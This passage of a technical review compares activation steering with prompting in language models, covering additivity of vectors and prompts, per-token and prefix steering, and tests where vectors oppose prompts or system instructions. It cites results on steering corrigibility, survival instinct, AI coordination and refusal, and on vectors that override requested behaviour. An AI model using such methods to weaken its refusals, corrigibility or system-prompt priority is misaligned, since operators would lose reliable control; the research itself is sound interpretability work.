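| Llama 3.1 8B, five personas | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, five personas | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 2 9B, five personas | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, persona questions | 0.98 | not reported |
| Llama 3.1 8B, traits it already tends to show | 0.87 | not reported |
| Llama 3.1 8B, relabelled sentiment | 0.96 | not reported |

The 70-billion-parameter model adopted the personas after only a few examples. In the sentiment task, the examples were financial sentences labelled "positive", "neutral" or "negative", with the meanings of the labels switched. The model needed many more examples to adopt the switched meanings than to adopt a persona, but the formula still fitted well.

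These are strong results for a formula with four constants, but the correlations make the test look harder than it was. Many of the averages were close to 1 because the models adopted the personas fairly early, so a formula that only separated the high plateau from the low one would already correlate well with the data. Predicting the crossover is a better test because it requires locating the change. Most of the held-out strengths also lay between strengths that Bigelow and colleagues had used for fitting. An operator can therefore use the formula to fill gaps in a set of measurements, but not to predict the effect of an untested vector. A high correlation also doesn't rule out modest departures from additivity.

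### Additivity with written instructions

The formula counts examples and has no term for a written instruction. But if additivity is general, it should also hold for the system prompts that Panickssery and colleagues combined with steering vectors in Llama 2 13B Chat. They did not make this comparison themselves, but we can calculate the predictions from their scores in the previous section:

predicted log-odds with both = log-odds with the prompt + log-odds with the vector − log-odds with neither

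For corrigibility, the score was 0.57 with neither the favourable prompt nor the vector, 0.79 with the prompt alone and 0.83 with the vector alone. In log-odds, these are 0.28, 1.32 and 1.59. If the effects add, the log-odds with both should be 1.32 + 1.59 − 0.28 = 2.63, or a probability of 0.93, which is what Panickssery and colleagues measured. Each cell in the table below gives the predicted score, then the measured one.

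| Behaviour | Prompt for, +1 | Prompt against, +1 | Prompt for, −1 | Prompt against, −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI coordination | 0.54 / 0.54 | 0.39 / 0.43 | 0.31 / 0.28 | 0.20 / 0.21 |
| Corrigibility | 0.93 / 0.93 | 0.81 / 0.59 | 0.70 / 0.54 | 0.41 / 0.32 |
| Hallucination | 0.77 / 0.87 | 0.73 / 0.68 | 0.40 / 0.47 | 0.35 / 0.42 |
| Myopic reward | 0.90 / 0.94 | 0.60 / 0.52 | 0.78 / 0.48 | 0.38 / 0.41 |
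| Survival instinct | 0.77 / 0.78 | 0.53 / 0.54 | 0.44 / 0.29 | 0.20 / 0.28 |
| Sycophancy | 0.64 / 0.63 | 0.57 / 0.57 | 0.60 / 0.57 | 0.53 / 0.55 |
| Refusal | 0.97 / 0.92 | 0.83 / 0.83 | 0.87 / 0.82 | 0.51 / 0.41 |

When the vector was added to a favourable prompt, the prediction was within 0.05 of the measured score for six of the seven behaviours. The exception was hallucination, which scored higher than predicted (0.87 instead of 0.77). Refusal scored lower than predicted (0.92 instead of 0.97), though this may again be noise.

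The largest errors occur where the prompt and the vector oppose each other. If their effects added up, adding the vector to the prompt against corrigibility would have raised the score from 0.53 to 0.81, but it reached only 0.59. Subtracting the vector with the prompt for myopic reward would have lowered the score from 0.81 to 0.78, but it fell to 0.48.

If the effects were additive, moving α from −1 to +1 would change the log-odds by the same amount under every prompt. In six of the seven behaviours, the change was largest under the favourable prompt. For myopic reward, it was 2.8 under the favourable prompt and 0.4 under the contrary one. Refusal was the exception, with changes of 0.9 and 1.9 respectively. This suggests that a prompt can alter how large a vector's effect is.

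Another possible explanation is that each score is an average probability over 50 questions, and averaging probabilities and then taking the log-odds gives a different result from averaging the log-odds directly. Suppose a model gives the matching answer with probability 0.05 on one question and 0.95 on another, for an average of 0.50. A vector that adds 1 to the log-odds of both raises the probabilities to 0.13 and 0.98. The average becomes 0.55, and its log-odds rise by only 0.2. If both questions had started at 0.50, the same vector would have raised the log-odds of the average by 1.

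A vector will therefore seem stronger under a prompt that makes the model's answers more alike, even if its effect on each answer hasn't changed. The published averages can't distinguish this apparent difference from a real interaction between the prompt and the vector. They suggest that the effects roughly add up when both push the model in the same direction, but don't show whether this holds when they push in opposite directions.

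Averaging also limits what the belief formula can predict. Bigelow and colleagues fitted it to averages over many random contexts and questions, and they note that it fits the averages better than it fits the raw data. An operator could use it to estimate how often a model will show a persona, but it may be wrong about any single answer.

### The range of strengths where effects add

The effects add only while the vector is fairly weak. In Llama 3.1 8B, the formula held for α between −3 and 3 with the three antisocial personalities, and between −1.5 and 1.5 with the two bleak outlooks. At much larger strengths, the probability of the persona's answer moved back towards 0.5, even with long prompts that would otherwise have brought it close to 1. A strong vector can therefore erase the effect of a prompt, which fits the proof by Taimeskhanov and colleagues that a transformer's output stops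 depending on the prompt as α grows.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, examined this range more closely, using the same Gemma and Qwen models and the same layers as Bigelow and colleagues. They compared how likely a model was to write each of two answers, one with the trait and one without it, and expressed the preference in log-odds. The preference rose in a nearly straight line for small α, then bent and finally levelled off. In this section's notation, their formula for the curve is

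log-odds = (aα + s)·D(α) + b

Here s is what the unsteered activation contributes, including the prompt's effect. D is a number between 0 and 1 that is close to 1 for small α and falls as steering pushes the activation away from the region it normally occupies. While D is close to 1, the vector and the prompt add as before. When D has fallen to 0.5, each has half its normal effect, so a prompt that would normally add 4 to the log-odds adds only 2.

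This would explain why a strong vector can both damage the text and remove the effect of a prompt. The curve accounted for more than 95% of the variation in most of the settings Xu and colleagues tested. But D has six adjustable constants, so a close fit is weaker evidence than it sounds. The experiments also varied the steering strength but not the prompt, so they didn't directly test whether a prompt's contribution shrinks in this way.

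Taimeskhanov and colleagues found a similar pattern in free text. For each steering strength, they sampled 32 answers to each of 12 prompts and had a judge model label whether the trait was present. The share of answers with the trait mostly followed an S-shaped curve as α rose, as a steady increase in log-odds would produce. They did not set out to measure combinations, so this result supports the vector's part of the formula but not the claim that its effect adds to a prompt's.

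### Limits of the theory

The theory covers a choice between a concept and its absence, but many traits do not divide so neatly. Even in the sentiment task, which had three labels, Bigelow and colleagues measured only whether the model followed the new labelling.

In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to six emotions. A model read stories and, after each sentence, rated how happy, sad, angry, frightening, surprising or disgusting the story was. The ratings varied together, following paths across a low-dimensional surface with happiness at one end and the negative emotions at the other. Steering towards happiness moved the whole path towards the happy end. A vector for one emotion can therefore change the ratings of others, which a formula for a single two-way concept doesn't cover.

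The stories also show why counting examples doesn't work for ordinary text. One sentence, such as a rescue at the end of a sad story, can reverse the ratings, while another changes almost nothing. The researchers conclude that belief updating still describes what happens, but is hard to put into a formula because the amount of evidence varies so much from text to text.

For the effects to add up, steering must also work. Bigelow and colleagues found that it usually worked at only one or a few layers, and that it had no clear effect in some models, including Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. They suggest that such a model may represent the concept non-linearly or not at all, or that the method for constructing the vector may be the problem.

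Another result fits poorly with the assumption that each concept has one fixed direction. Bigelow and colleagues found that vectors built for one persona from prompts that already contained examples pointed in a noticeably different direction from vectors built without examples. They also had a weaker effect when scaled to the same length. The theory does not predict this, and the researchers do not explain it.

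Finally, most people prompt a model with written instructions, which may not work the same way as examples. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) compared the two using function vectors, activation patterns that cause a model to perform a particular task. Examples and instructions for the same task activated partly overlapping mechanisms but did not produce a common representation. The two representations worked better together than separately. An instruction may therefore have an effect that more examples would not, and fitting the formula to examples doesn't show how large that effect will be.

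## Does steering only repeat what a prompt already does inside the model?

Researchers often build a steering vector from prompted answers, so the vector may only copy the prompt's effect. Using it with the same prompt would then seem pointless. They can test whether the vector is a copy by comparing how the prompt and the vector each change the activations.

### A prompt written as an intervention

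In *Steer Like the LLM*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Geert Heyman and Frederik Vandeputte measure a prompt's effect by subtraction. They let the model answer a question with a steering instruction in the prompt, such as a request to flatter the user. They then run the finished answer through the model twice, once after the full prompt and once after the question alone. The answer's words are the same both times, so any difference in a token's activation comes from the instruction:

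Δᵢ = activation of token i with the instruction − activation of token i without it

Adding Δᵢ to the unprompted activation of each token gives exactly the prompted activation. In this sense, every prompt is a form of activation steering, but with a different vector for each token and each text.

The prompt's effect reduces to an ordinary steering vector, αv, if the differences Δᵢ all have the same direction and size. In an invented example with two-entry activations, the differences for an answer's three tokens are (4, 2), (0.2, 0.1) and (1.8, 0.9). These are 2, 0.1 and 0.9 times (2, 1), so they share a direction but differ in size. A constant vector with the average coefficient, 1, would push the first token half as hard as the prompt does and the second token ten times as hard.

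Heyman and Vandeputte found this kind of unevenness in real models, where the instruction changed some tokens strongly and barely affected others. When Llama 3.2 3B flattered the user, the effect was largest at the breaks between sentences and at points where the answer could have continued in different ways. This fits how attention works, since each token has its own attention weights on the instruction.

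The effect also varied by layer. Some layers added almost nothing, except on the first few tokens of the question, while layers between them added much more. In eight of nine combinations of model and trait, the layer that earlier work had found best for steering was either the last layer with a large contribution or the one just after it. A vector therefore seems to work best at the depth where a prompt has already had most of its effect.

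### A coefficient for each token

Heyman and Vandeputte's method, Prompt Steering Replacement, keeps the single direction but lets the strength vary:

h' = h + α·λ(h)·v, where λ(h) = max(0, w·h + b)

The weights w and the constant b determine, from each token's own activation, how strongly the vector v steers that token. Training adjusts v, w and b to bring the steered activations as close as possible to the prompted ones. For personas, the researchers trained only on coherent answers that showed the trait. The steering therefore learns from cases where the prompt worked, and can in principle do better than the prompt does on average.

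They tested three traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination. The table shows average trait scores out of 100, with each method's strength set so that its text was as coherent as the prompted text.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Constant vector trained to imitate the prompt, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
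| Per-token strength, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Constant vectors trained to imitate the prompt, every layer | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Per-token strength, every layer | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

When the researchers steered at one layer, varying the strength from token to token raised the score by 9 to 25 points. Training the vector instead of taking a difference in means had an effect of similar size. But when they steered at every layer, constant vectors did about as well as the per-token version, and both scored close to the prompt or better. Steering can therefore produce the trait without copying the uneven way a prompt acts.

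The activations suggest why. Heyman and Vandeputte measured the distance between each method's effect on the activations and the prompt's effect, divided by the size of the prompt's effect. A score of 0 means the method reproduced the prompt's effect exactly, and 1 means it came no closer than an unsteered model. Vectors added at one layer scored above 1 at that layer, so they left the activations further from the prompted state than no steering would have. The score fell below 1 in later layers, where the model's own processing had partly turned the vectors' effect into one more like the prompt's.

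The per-token version at every layer came closest to the prompt's effect. From layer 10 of Llama 3.2 3B onwards, it matched the effect of a sycophancy prompt more closely than did other prompts that asked for the same trait in different words. This comparison somewhat favours the per-token version, which learned from five wordings at once. It probably approximates their average, which is closer to each wording than the wordings are to one another.

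On AxBench, where the model must include a named concept in its answer, per-token steering at every layer scored 0.87 out of 2 with Gemma 2 2B and 1.12 with Gemma 2 9B. Prompting scored 0.73 and 1.08, and steering one layer with a difference-in-means vector scored 0.18 and 0.32. The steered answers contained more of the concept, but the smaller model's were noticeably less relevant to the question. A stronger model wrote the training answers, which may explain part of the lead over prompting. Steering one layer of the 9B model scored 0.90 whether the strength was constant or varied by token.

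The results were weaker on the format instructions from IFEval. Phi-3 Mini followed 69% of them with the best per-token version and 73% with prompting. The corresponding figures were 69% and 67% for Gemma 2 2B, 61% and 62% for Mistral 7B, and 72% and 86% for Gemma 2 9B. The two methods were therefore within four points of each other in the three weaker models, but prompting was 14 points ahead in the strongest one.

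This version was trained to make the prompted answers likely, without having to match the prompt's activations. The version trained to match them did worse in all four models, and for several instructions training barely reduced the mismatch. The effect of these instructions probably doesn't lie along one direction, so the first assumption fails as well as the second.

Part of the gap between steering and prompting comes from details that a single vector cannot supply. Five of the twelve instruction types include such a detail, for example the number of sections to write. With these five types excluded, per-token steering at every layer beat prompting in three of the four models. The conference summary of *Steer Like the LLM* also limits the method to single instructions, so the method cannot yet replace a full system prompt.

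### How long a vector has to act

An operator usually adds a steering vector at every token while the model generates text, whereas a prompt stays at the start of the text and affects later tokens through attention. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Xudong Zhu and Zhihui Zhu ask whether a steering vector can also work this way.

The theory covers one attention head, with all other activations held fixed. A head's output is a weighted average of the tokens' values. Suppose the last token of a question has weight 1 and value 2, and the other tokens have a total weight of 3 and value 0. A prompt adds one token with weight 1 and value 6, so the output is (2 + 6)/5 = 1.6. Without the extra token, the head gives the same output if the last token has weight 2 and value 4, because (2 × 4)/5 = 1.6. Adding a suitable vector to the last token can make both changes, and so exactly reproduce the prompt's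 effect on the head, provided that some direction changes the token's weight without changing its value.

The same vector keeps the match exact for other queries that differ from the original only in certain directions. A later token's query may also differ in other directions, and the error can grow with the size of that difference. In OLMo 3 7B, the error tended to grow as Zhu and Zhu lengthened the prompt or steered more tokens. They don't claim that a vector and a prompt are equivalent across a whole model during free generation.

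They then tested the idea on behaviour. In prefix steering, they added a vector only at the last token of the prompt, or only at five tokens starting there. They used four Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The tasks were refusing harmful requests, controlling sentiment, controlling politeness, and writing the final answer to a maths problem either in a box or in plain text.

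Steering one or five tokens often kept much of the control gained by steering every token, and reduced accuracy less on general knowledge or maths questions. In one example, a model steered only at the end of a harmful request wrote "Sorry" and went on to refuse without further steering. Steering briefly before the model began reasoning also changed the format of its final answer. However, steering every token gave stronger control in some settings.

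Prompting worked well for sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, while steering gave stronger control over refusals and plain-text answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models may tend to box mathematical answers, so a request for plain text has to overcome that tendency. This resembles Bas and Novak's earlier result that vectors outperformed prompts most for hallucination, which developers train models to avoid.

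Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, also limited steering to a few prompt tokens, but trained their vectors for this purpose. On AxBench, these vectors outperformed vectors that acted on the whole text. The trained vectors work mainly by changing the keys and values that the model stores for the steered tokens. Attention then carries the change to later tokens, as it would carry the effect of an instruction. A constant vector added near the start can therefore affect the answer unevenly, because each later token receives a different amount of the change.

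It is unclear how much of the lasting effect depends on these stored activations. A model that has written "Sorry" will probably keep refusing because of the word itself, and Zhu and Zhu's experiments don't separate that effect from the effect of the stored activations.

### From a vector to text and back

If a vector and a prompt can do the same job, it should be possible to turn one into the other. Akar (2026) tried this in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zurich, using a vector that makes Gemma 2 2B answer English prompts in German. The vector succeeded on 27 of 30 prompts. For each prompt, an automated search then found a text meant to have the same effect on the activations as the vector, and these texts succeeded on 26 of the 30.

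Akar next averaged the changes that the texts caused in the activations and used the result as a steering vector. This averaged vector succeeded on 24 of the 30 prompts. Vectors made from each prompt's own text succeeded on 19, so averaging probably removed effects specific to individual texts.

For this behaviour, a vector and a text were close to interchangeable. But the search chose texts by how closely they matched the original vector's effect, so a vector recovered from them should resemble the original. Answering in German is also a simple behaviour, largely determined by the first few words of the answer. With only 30 prompts, the difference between 24 and 27 successes could easily be chance.

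*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves under fairly general assumptions that almost surely no prompt produces exactly the same activations as steering. A model accepts a finite number of prompts, so prompts can produce only a finite set of points in a continuous activation space. Adding a steering vector to one of these points has probability zero of landing on another. The proof covers difference-in-means vectors. Even if someone designs a vector to match a prompted activation at one token, the steered and prompted activations will almost surely differ at the next.

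The proof is compatible with Akar's result because it excludes only an exact match and leaves open how close a prompt can come. Similarly, a number chosen at random between 0 and 1 almost surely isn't a decimal with six places, but such a decimal always lies within a millionth of it. Mishra and colleagues also looked for matching prompts for three models and found none, but nobody can search all possible prompts. They warn that making a model misbehave by steering it doesn't show that a user could cause the same misbehaviour with text.

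### Vectors for competing ethical frameworks

A steering vector may reproduce a prompt's general effect but lose what was specific to that prompt. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, tested this with Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. They built each vector by subtracting the activations under a neutral instruction ("Give a decision and a concise explanation of the reasons for it") from those under an instruction to apply the framework. They then steered Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3.5 9B on new moral dilemmas.

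A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 1 for both frameworks. This makes it possible to calculate selectivity, which shows whether a method produced the requested framework or just more ethical reasoning of any kind:

selectivity = change in the requested framework's score − change in the other framework's score

Prompting raised the score for the requested framework and lowered the other, with a selectivity of 0.75 to 1. The vectors moved both scores in the same way. At every strength in the main experiment, their average selectivity was below 1/12 (about 0.08), the smallest difference that Xu and Sun counted as useful. At the lower strength, the Kantian and utilitarian vectors produced word-for-word the same answer in a fifth to more than half of the pairs. In Qwen, most of these answers matched the unsteered one, so the vectors had not changed the text. In Llama and OLMo, nearly all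 of them differed from the unsteered answer, so both vectors had changed the text in the same way.

The reason is that the two vectors are mostly the same. Each is the sum of a part they share and a specific part that differs only in sign. For example, if the Kantian vector were (4, 1) and the utilitarian one (4, −1), the shared part would be (4, 0) and the specific part would be (0, 1) or (0, −1). The specific part would make up 1/17 of each vector's squared length, or about 6%. In the real vectors it made up 5% to 8%. The shared part pointed in much the same direction as the effect of a general request to apply an ethical framework without naming one, so the vectors had captured the request to reason ethically but very little about which framework to use.

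Subtracting one framework's vector from the other leaves only the part that distinguishes them. Steering along this distinguishing direction at its natural length recovered about a tenth of prompting's selectivity. This may not be a real effect, since a random vector as long as the original framework vectors recovered about as much. At greater strengths, the distinguishing direction recovered a quarter to four-tenths of prompting's selectivity before answer quality fell too far.

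Adding more information at a single token didn't help. Xu and Sun replaced the activation of the last prompt token, at every layer, with the activation it had under the framework instruction. The model then gave the first word of the answer the same probabilities as it would have with the instruction in the prompt, but the rest of the answer still recovered at most a tenth of the selectivity. They conclude that the instruction works from its own position in the text, where the model can attend to it throughout the answer. This may explain the contrast with prefix steering, since a refusal depends mainly on how the answer begins, while an ethical argument has to use the framework throughout.

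Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone overlap much less in direction, and the same method worked better for them. Each vector moved the answers towards its own tone, and at twice their natural length the vectors recovered 25% to 40% of a tone prompt's selectivity. How much of a prompt a vector captures therefore depends partly on what the researcher compares the prompt with. Comparing a Kantian instruction with a neutral one mainly picks up the request to use a framework of any kind.

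The main test used only eight dilemmas, one layer and low steering strengths (at most half the vectors' natural length). Later tests with 24 more dilemmas, other layers and greater strengths gave similar results, though a few vector pairs reached the 1/12 threshold. Scores from two judge models supported the same overall conclusions, but their Kantian scores agreed only weakly. All the vectors came from simple calculations on activations, and a trained method such as Prompt Steering Replacement might separate the frameworks better.

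### Adding a vector to the prompt it imitates

Even a faithful copy of a prompt's effect can be useful if the prompt doesn't push hard enough. Heyman and Vandeputte tested this on IFEval by steering models that already had the format instruction in their prompt. These are the percentages of instructions followed, with both kinds of vector trained to make the prompted answers likely and applied at one layer:

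| Model | No intervention | Prompt | Constant vector | Prompt + constant vector | Per-token vector | Prompt + per-token vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 11.9 | 72.5 | 11.6 | 78.9 | 62.8 | 89.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.6 | 66.8 | 10.7 | 74.2 | 54.9 | 83.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.8 | 61.8 | 19.0 | 77.6 | 62.7 | 85.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.4 | 85.7 | 13.4 | 91.5 | 66.1 | 93.1 |

The per-token vector was trained on successful prompted answers, yet adding it to the prompt gained 7 to 24 points over the prompt alone. So a vector can repeat what a prompt does and still help. If a model follows an instruction only 70% of the time, steering it further in the same direction can make it comply in some of the remaining cases.

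The constant vector alone had almost no effect in three of the four models, but combining it with the prompt added 6 to 16 points over the prompt alone in all four. This fits the belief-updating model of Bigelow and colleagues, in which a weak vector has little effect until a prompt brings the behaviour near the crossover.

The researchers fixed the steering strength α at 1 for these vectors, so the gains don't come from tuning it. But the vectors were built from training examples for each type of instruction, while the prompt was a plain request that nobody tried to improve. The per-token vector also lowered coherence by up to six points out of 100. Steering at every layer sometimes reduced accuracy. In Gemma 2 9B, the prompt combined with constant vectors at every layer reached 85.2%, slightly below the prompt alone.

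Like a prompt, a constant vector can push the model towards a general tendency, such as flattery, German or ethical reasoning. But it lacks most of the prompt's content, such as the number of sections or the choice of framework. It also pushes equally wherever the operator adds it, though attention can spread the effect unevenly over later tokens. It can't express a condition, such as a prompt's request for short answers except when the user wants code, because αv is the same in both cases. A learned per-token coefficient might capture such a rule, but none of these experiments tested one.

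When a prompt and a vector are combined, the prompt should therefore supply the details and conditions, and the vector can strengthen the general tendency. Adding the vector should help most when a model understands an instruction but doesn't follow it reliably. If the model gets a detail wrong, strengthening the general tendency is unlikely to correct it. For example, adding a Kantian vector to a Kantian prompt might only increase ethical reasoning in general.

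Only Heyman and Vandeputte tested whether a vector adds to the effect of a prompt that asks for the same thing. Zhu and Zhu, Akar, Mishra and colleagues, and Xu and Sun compared steering with prompting but didn't combine them, and Bao and colleagues mainly compared two kinds of vector. The evidence that a vector can strengthen a prompt with the same aim therefore comes only from format instructions in four models with at most 9 billion parameters.

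## What happens when the prompt and the vector pull in opposite directions?

Testing a prompt and a vector that push in opposite directions shows which has more influence on the answer at the strengths used. If both push towards the same trait, the score is often too close to its maximum to show what each contributes.

The additive formula of Bigelow and colleagues predicts the outcome of such conflicts. Suppose a prompt against a trait puts the trait's log-odds at −3, a probability of about 0.05, and each unit of α adds 1. The trait is then more likely than not only if α is above 3. If the text breaks down at α = 2, the vector can't override this prompt at any usable strength, though it could override one that put the log-odds at −1. The outcome therefore depends on the strength of the prompt, the strength of the vector, and how much steering is possible before the text degrades.

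A conflict test also needs a control, usually a random vector of the same length. Any large disturbance can weaken a prompt's effect, and the model may then behave as it would have without the prompt. This would look like an override even if the vector's direction didn't matter.

The contrary prompts that Panickssery and colleagues tested gave a mixed picture, and two later studies reached nearly opposite conclusions.

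### Personality descriptions against vectors

Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, found that the prompt dominated. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item personality questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters and briefly explain every answer. They used the answers to score each character on the Big Five personality traits, and the explanations as its description. They then put these descriptions into prompts, recorded the activations, and used linear regression to find the direction at each layer that best predicted each trait score.

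To test steering, they gave the model ten statements and asked it to choose the five that fitted it best. Five were typical of extraverts ("I am the life of the party") and five of introverts ("I keep in the background"). They added the extraversion vector at the last token of the prompt, in every layer, with α between −0.4 and 0.4. Stronger steering produced gibberish. Without a character description, raising α moved the choices in steps from introverted to extraverted. When the system prompt described an extravert, the model chose extraverted statements at every α, so steering had no visible effect. The paper shows these results in charts, without percentages.

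Frising and Balcells suggest that language models may prioritize written instructions over changes to their activations. Their test supports a narrower conclusion because it covered only one trait and used an extraverted description, so only negative values of α opposed the prompt. The description was also unusually strong. It came from explanations of questionnaire answers, and half of the ten test statements came from the same questionnaire, so the prompt may have nearly contained the answers.

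The vectors were fairly weak. Only those built from average activations over the prompt or the answer shifted the choices, and those built from the last prompt token did not steer reliably. In open-ended answers, steering had little effect even without a character description. Here a strong prompt outweighed a weak vector, as the additive formula would predict.

### Requests for a programming language or library

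Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026), in *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, found that vectors could often compete with an explicit request or override it. They steered CodeGemma 7B, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and Llama 3.1 8B between five pairs of options:

- PyTorch and TensorFlow, for machine learning
- Python and C++
- STL and Boost, two collections of C++ code
- Matplotlib and Seaborn, for drawing charts
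- NumPy and CuPy, for numerical work

Each vector was a difference in means, added at every token position in one layer chosen using half of the prompts. In the conflict test, the prompt asked for one option and the vector steered the model towards the other. A judge model then labelled which option the code used.

Steering against the request worked best when the target was PyTorch, TensorFlow, Python, STL or NumPy. It was weaker and less consistent for Boost, Seaborn and CuPy. Overrides were strongest on Qwen but also varied most between targets, while effects on Llama were more moderate. As in the personality study, the success rates appear only in charts, and the paper doesn't give the α used in the conflict test. In a separate test of Matplotlib and Seaborn on CodeGemma, Rahman and colleagues used neutral prompts and raised α from 1 to 4.5. This increased control over the choice of library,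 but beyond a moderate strength the code became repetitive or incomplete.

The judge checked only which language or library the code used, so an apparent override could be code that doesn't run. The conflict test also had no random vector as a control. The models already tended to use common options such as Python and NumPy when the prompt was neutral, so a vector that merely disrupted the request could have returned them to those defaults.

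Rahman and colleagues describe the easier targets as common and the harder ones as rare, but they didn't measure how often each occurs in the training data. The additive formula offers another explanation for the difference. Suppose a model's default favours NumPy over CuPy by 2 in log-odds, a request for either library shifts the log-odds by 3, and a vector shifts them by 2:

| Request | Vector | Log-odds of NumPy | Probability that the vector's target is used |
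|---|---|---|---|
| CuPy | Towards NumPy | 2 − 3 + 2 = 1 | 0.73 |
| NumPy | Towards CuPy | 2 + 3 − 2 = 3 | 0.05 |

The vectors are equally strong in this invented case, but only the one that agrees with the default overrides the request. The default may reflect training frequency, but the result wouldn't show that common targets have better vectors. The pairs also overlap, since Seaborn is built on Matplotlib and code that uses Boost usually uses STL too. This overlap may make a switch to the rarer option harder to produce or detect.

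### Choosing between two instructions in the prompt

Some related experiments put both sides of the conflict in the prompt and use a vector to influence which one the model follows. The vector doesn't have to supply any content, because the prompt already contains it.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studied conflicts between system prompt and user instructions. Llama 3.1 8B nearly always followed each instruction when it was given alone, but when the two conflicted, the model followed the system prompt only 10% of the time. For each of four kinds of conflict, such as bulleted against numbered lists, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict from the activations which side the model would follow. They averaged the four classifiers' directions into one vector and added it at layer 12. At α = 7, the share of answers that followed the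 system prompt rose from 13.2% to 53.0%.

They counted only answers that passed a quality check, because the raw score can count broken answers as successes. With another vector, the raw score reached 0.276 while 98.3% of the answers were repetition loops. Even with the check, some successes were doubtful. In one case, the system prompt required the present tense and the user required the past. The steered model used the future tense ("You will not be able to find any practical ways to save money"), and the automatic test accepted this because it checked mainly for past-tense verbs.

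The effect also varied greatly between conflicts. The researchers tested each of the four in both directions. In six of the eight cases, the model followed the system prompt more than 65% of the time at the best steering strength. Steering had little effect in the other two. When the system prompt asked for plain text and the user asked for JSON, steering towards the system prompt succeeded 85% of the time, but it almost never worked when the system prompt asked for JSON and the user asked for plain text.

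Razmara, Azizi and Aryashad (2026), in *One Skill Takes Over*, asked whether steering could make a model follow two skills at once. A skill is a file that tells a coding agent how to do a particular job, such as writing a commit message. For each of 16 jobs, they wrote two skills with six rules each. Most of the rules were compatible, but when both files were in the prompt, models followed every rule unique to one skill and none unique to the other in 45% to 78% of outputs.

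The researchers built a vector from the activations at the last prompt token by subtracting the average for cases where the second-listed skill prevailed from the average for cases where the first did. They used data from the other 15 jobs, so the vector contained nothing specific to the job under test. They then steered three models towards the losing skill, adding the vector at every token in one layer. The vector's length was 0.4 times that of a typical activation for the two Qwen models and 0.6 times for Llama. These are the results for 89 to 100 outputs per model, at the setting that worked best for switching skills:

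| Model | Same skill prevailed | Other skill prevailed | Both followed | Partial or neither | Other skill prevailed, random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 13% | 49% | 8% | 30% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9% | 48% | 0% | 43% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% | 38% | 8% | 28% | 0% |

The comparison with random vectors shows that the steering direction mattered, but steering mostly changed which rules the model followed, not how many. Steered outputs followed 56% to 62% of the rules that could be met together, compared with about 57% without steering. At the settings chosen to make the models follow both skills, at most 13% of outputs did so, and on Llama a random vector did equally well. Doubling the steering strength on Qwen3 4B damaged the text, and up to 44% of outputs then followed none of the rules specific to either skill.

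This fits how Razmara and colleagues built the vector, which points from "the second skill prevails" to "the first skill prevails". Nothing in that comparison represents following both. Changing the prompt worked much better. When they ended both files with the same worked example of following both skills, six models followed 90% to 96% of the compatible rules.

The researchers also made vectors for the skills themselves by subtracting the activations of a model writing with one skill from those of a model writing with the other. These vectors changed the outcome about as often as random vectors did. It may therefore be easier to add a signal for which instruction to follow than to add the content of the instruction.

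*Hidden Commitment* (2026) reports a similar result for a choice between two documents. An unsteered Qwen model based its answer on the second document in 51.5% of 200 cases. Steering raised this share to 74.7% or lowered it to 32.2%, depending on the sign, while a random vector left it between 51.0% and 52.3%. The effect was much weaker in a Gemma model, where steering changed the chosen document in 28 of 960 cases, compared with 2 for a random vector.

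### A vector meant to strengthen the system prompt

Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, tried to make Llama 3.1 8B obey its system prompt when the user contradicted it. Models tend to follow an instruction more reliably if the prompt attributes it to a majority of people, so Zeng subtracted the average activation for system–user conflicts from the average for majority–minority conflicts and added the difference at layer 12.

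Zeng concludes that the vector strengthens instruction following in general, whatever the source of the instruction. In one test, the system prompt required the word "like" at least ten times and the user wanted it fewer than two times. At α = 8 the model used it 20 times. When Zeng swapped the two instructions, the model used it 339 times, following the user and violating the system prompt.

The evidence for this is weak. There are only a few examples, and some look more like damaged text than obedience. The 339 uses of "like" came from one repeated phrase. In a test of answer length, steering shortened the answers whether the prompt or the vector was meant to make them short, and at α = 10 the model wrote "I is a fascinating city known at the West." Random vectors sometimes had similar effects. The study does show that a vector from one kind of conflict may not transfer to another, and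 Zeng also found that the directions that predict the outcome differ between the two kinds.

### What might explain the different results

The strength of the prompt is the factor with the best experimental support. Bigelow and colleagues varied the number of examples in the prompt while subtracting a persona vector, and found that more examples could outweigh the opposing vector. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) varied a written instruction instead. They steered models towards topics unrelated to the user's question, such as body positions when the question was about probability. In 3.8% of responses, Llama 3.3 70B wrote something like "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a better answer while the steering continued. This rose to 14.8% when the prompt also told the model to stop and return to the question if it went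 off-topic.

You can't tell how strong a prompt is from its wording alone. Balp-Straffon and colleagues found that declaring the system prompt "locked" and giving it absolute priority raised compliance by 0.27 in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, but had almost no effect on Llama 3.1 8B. They didn't combine these wordings with steering in a way that would show how much more α each one requires.

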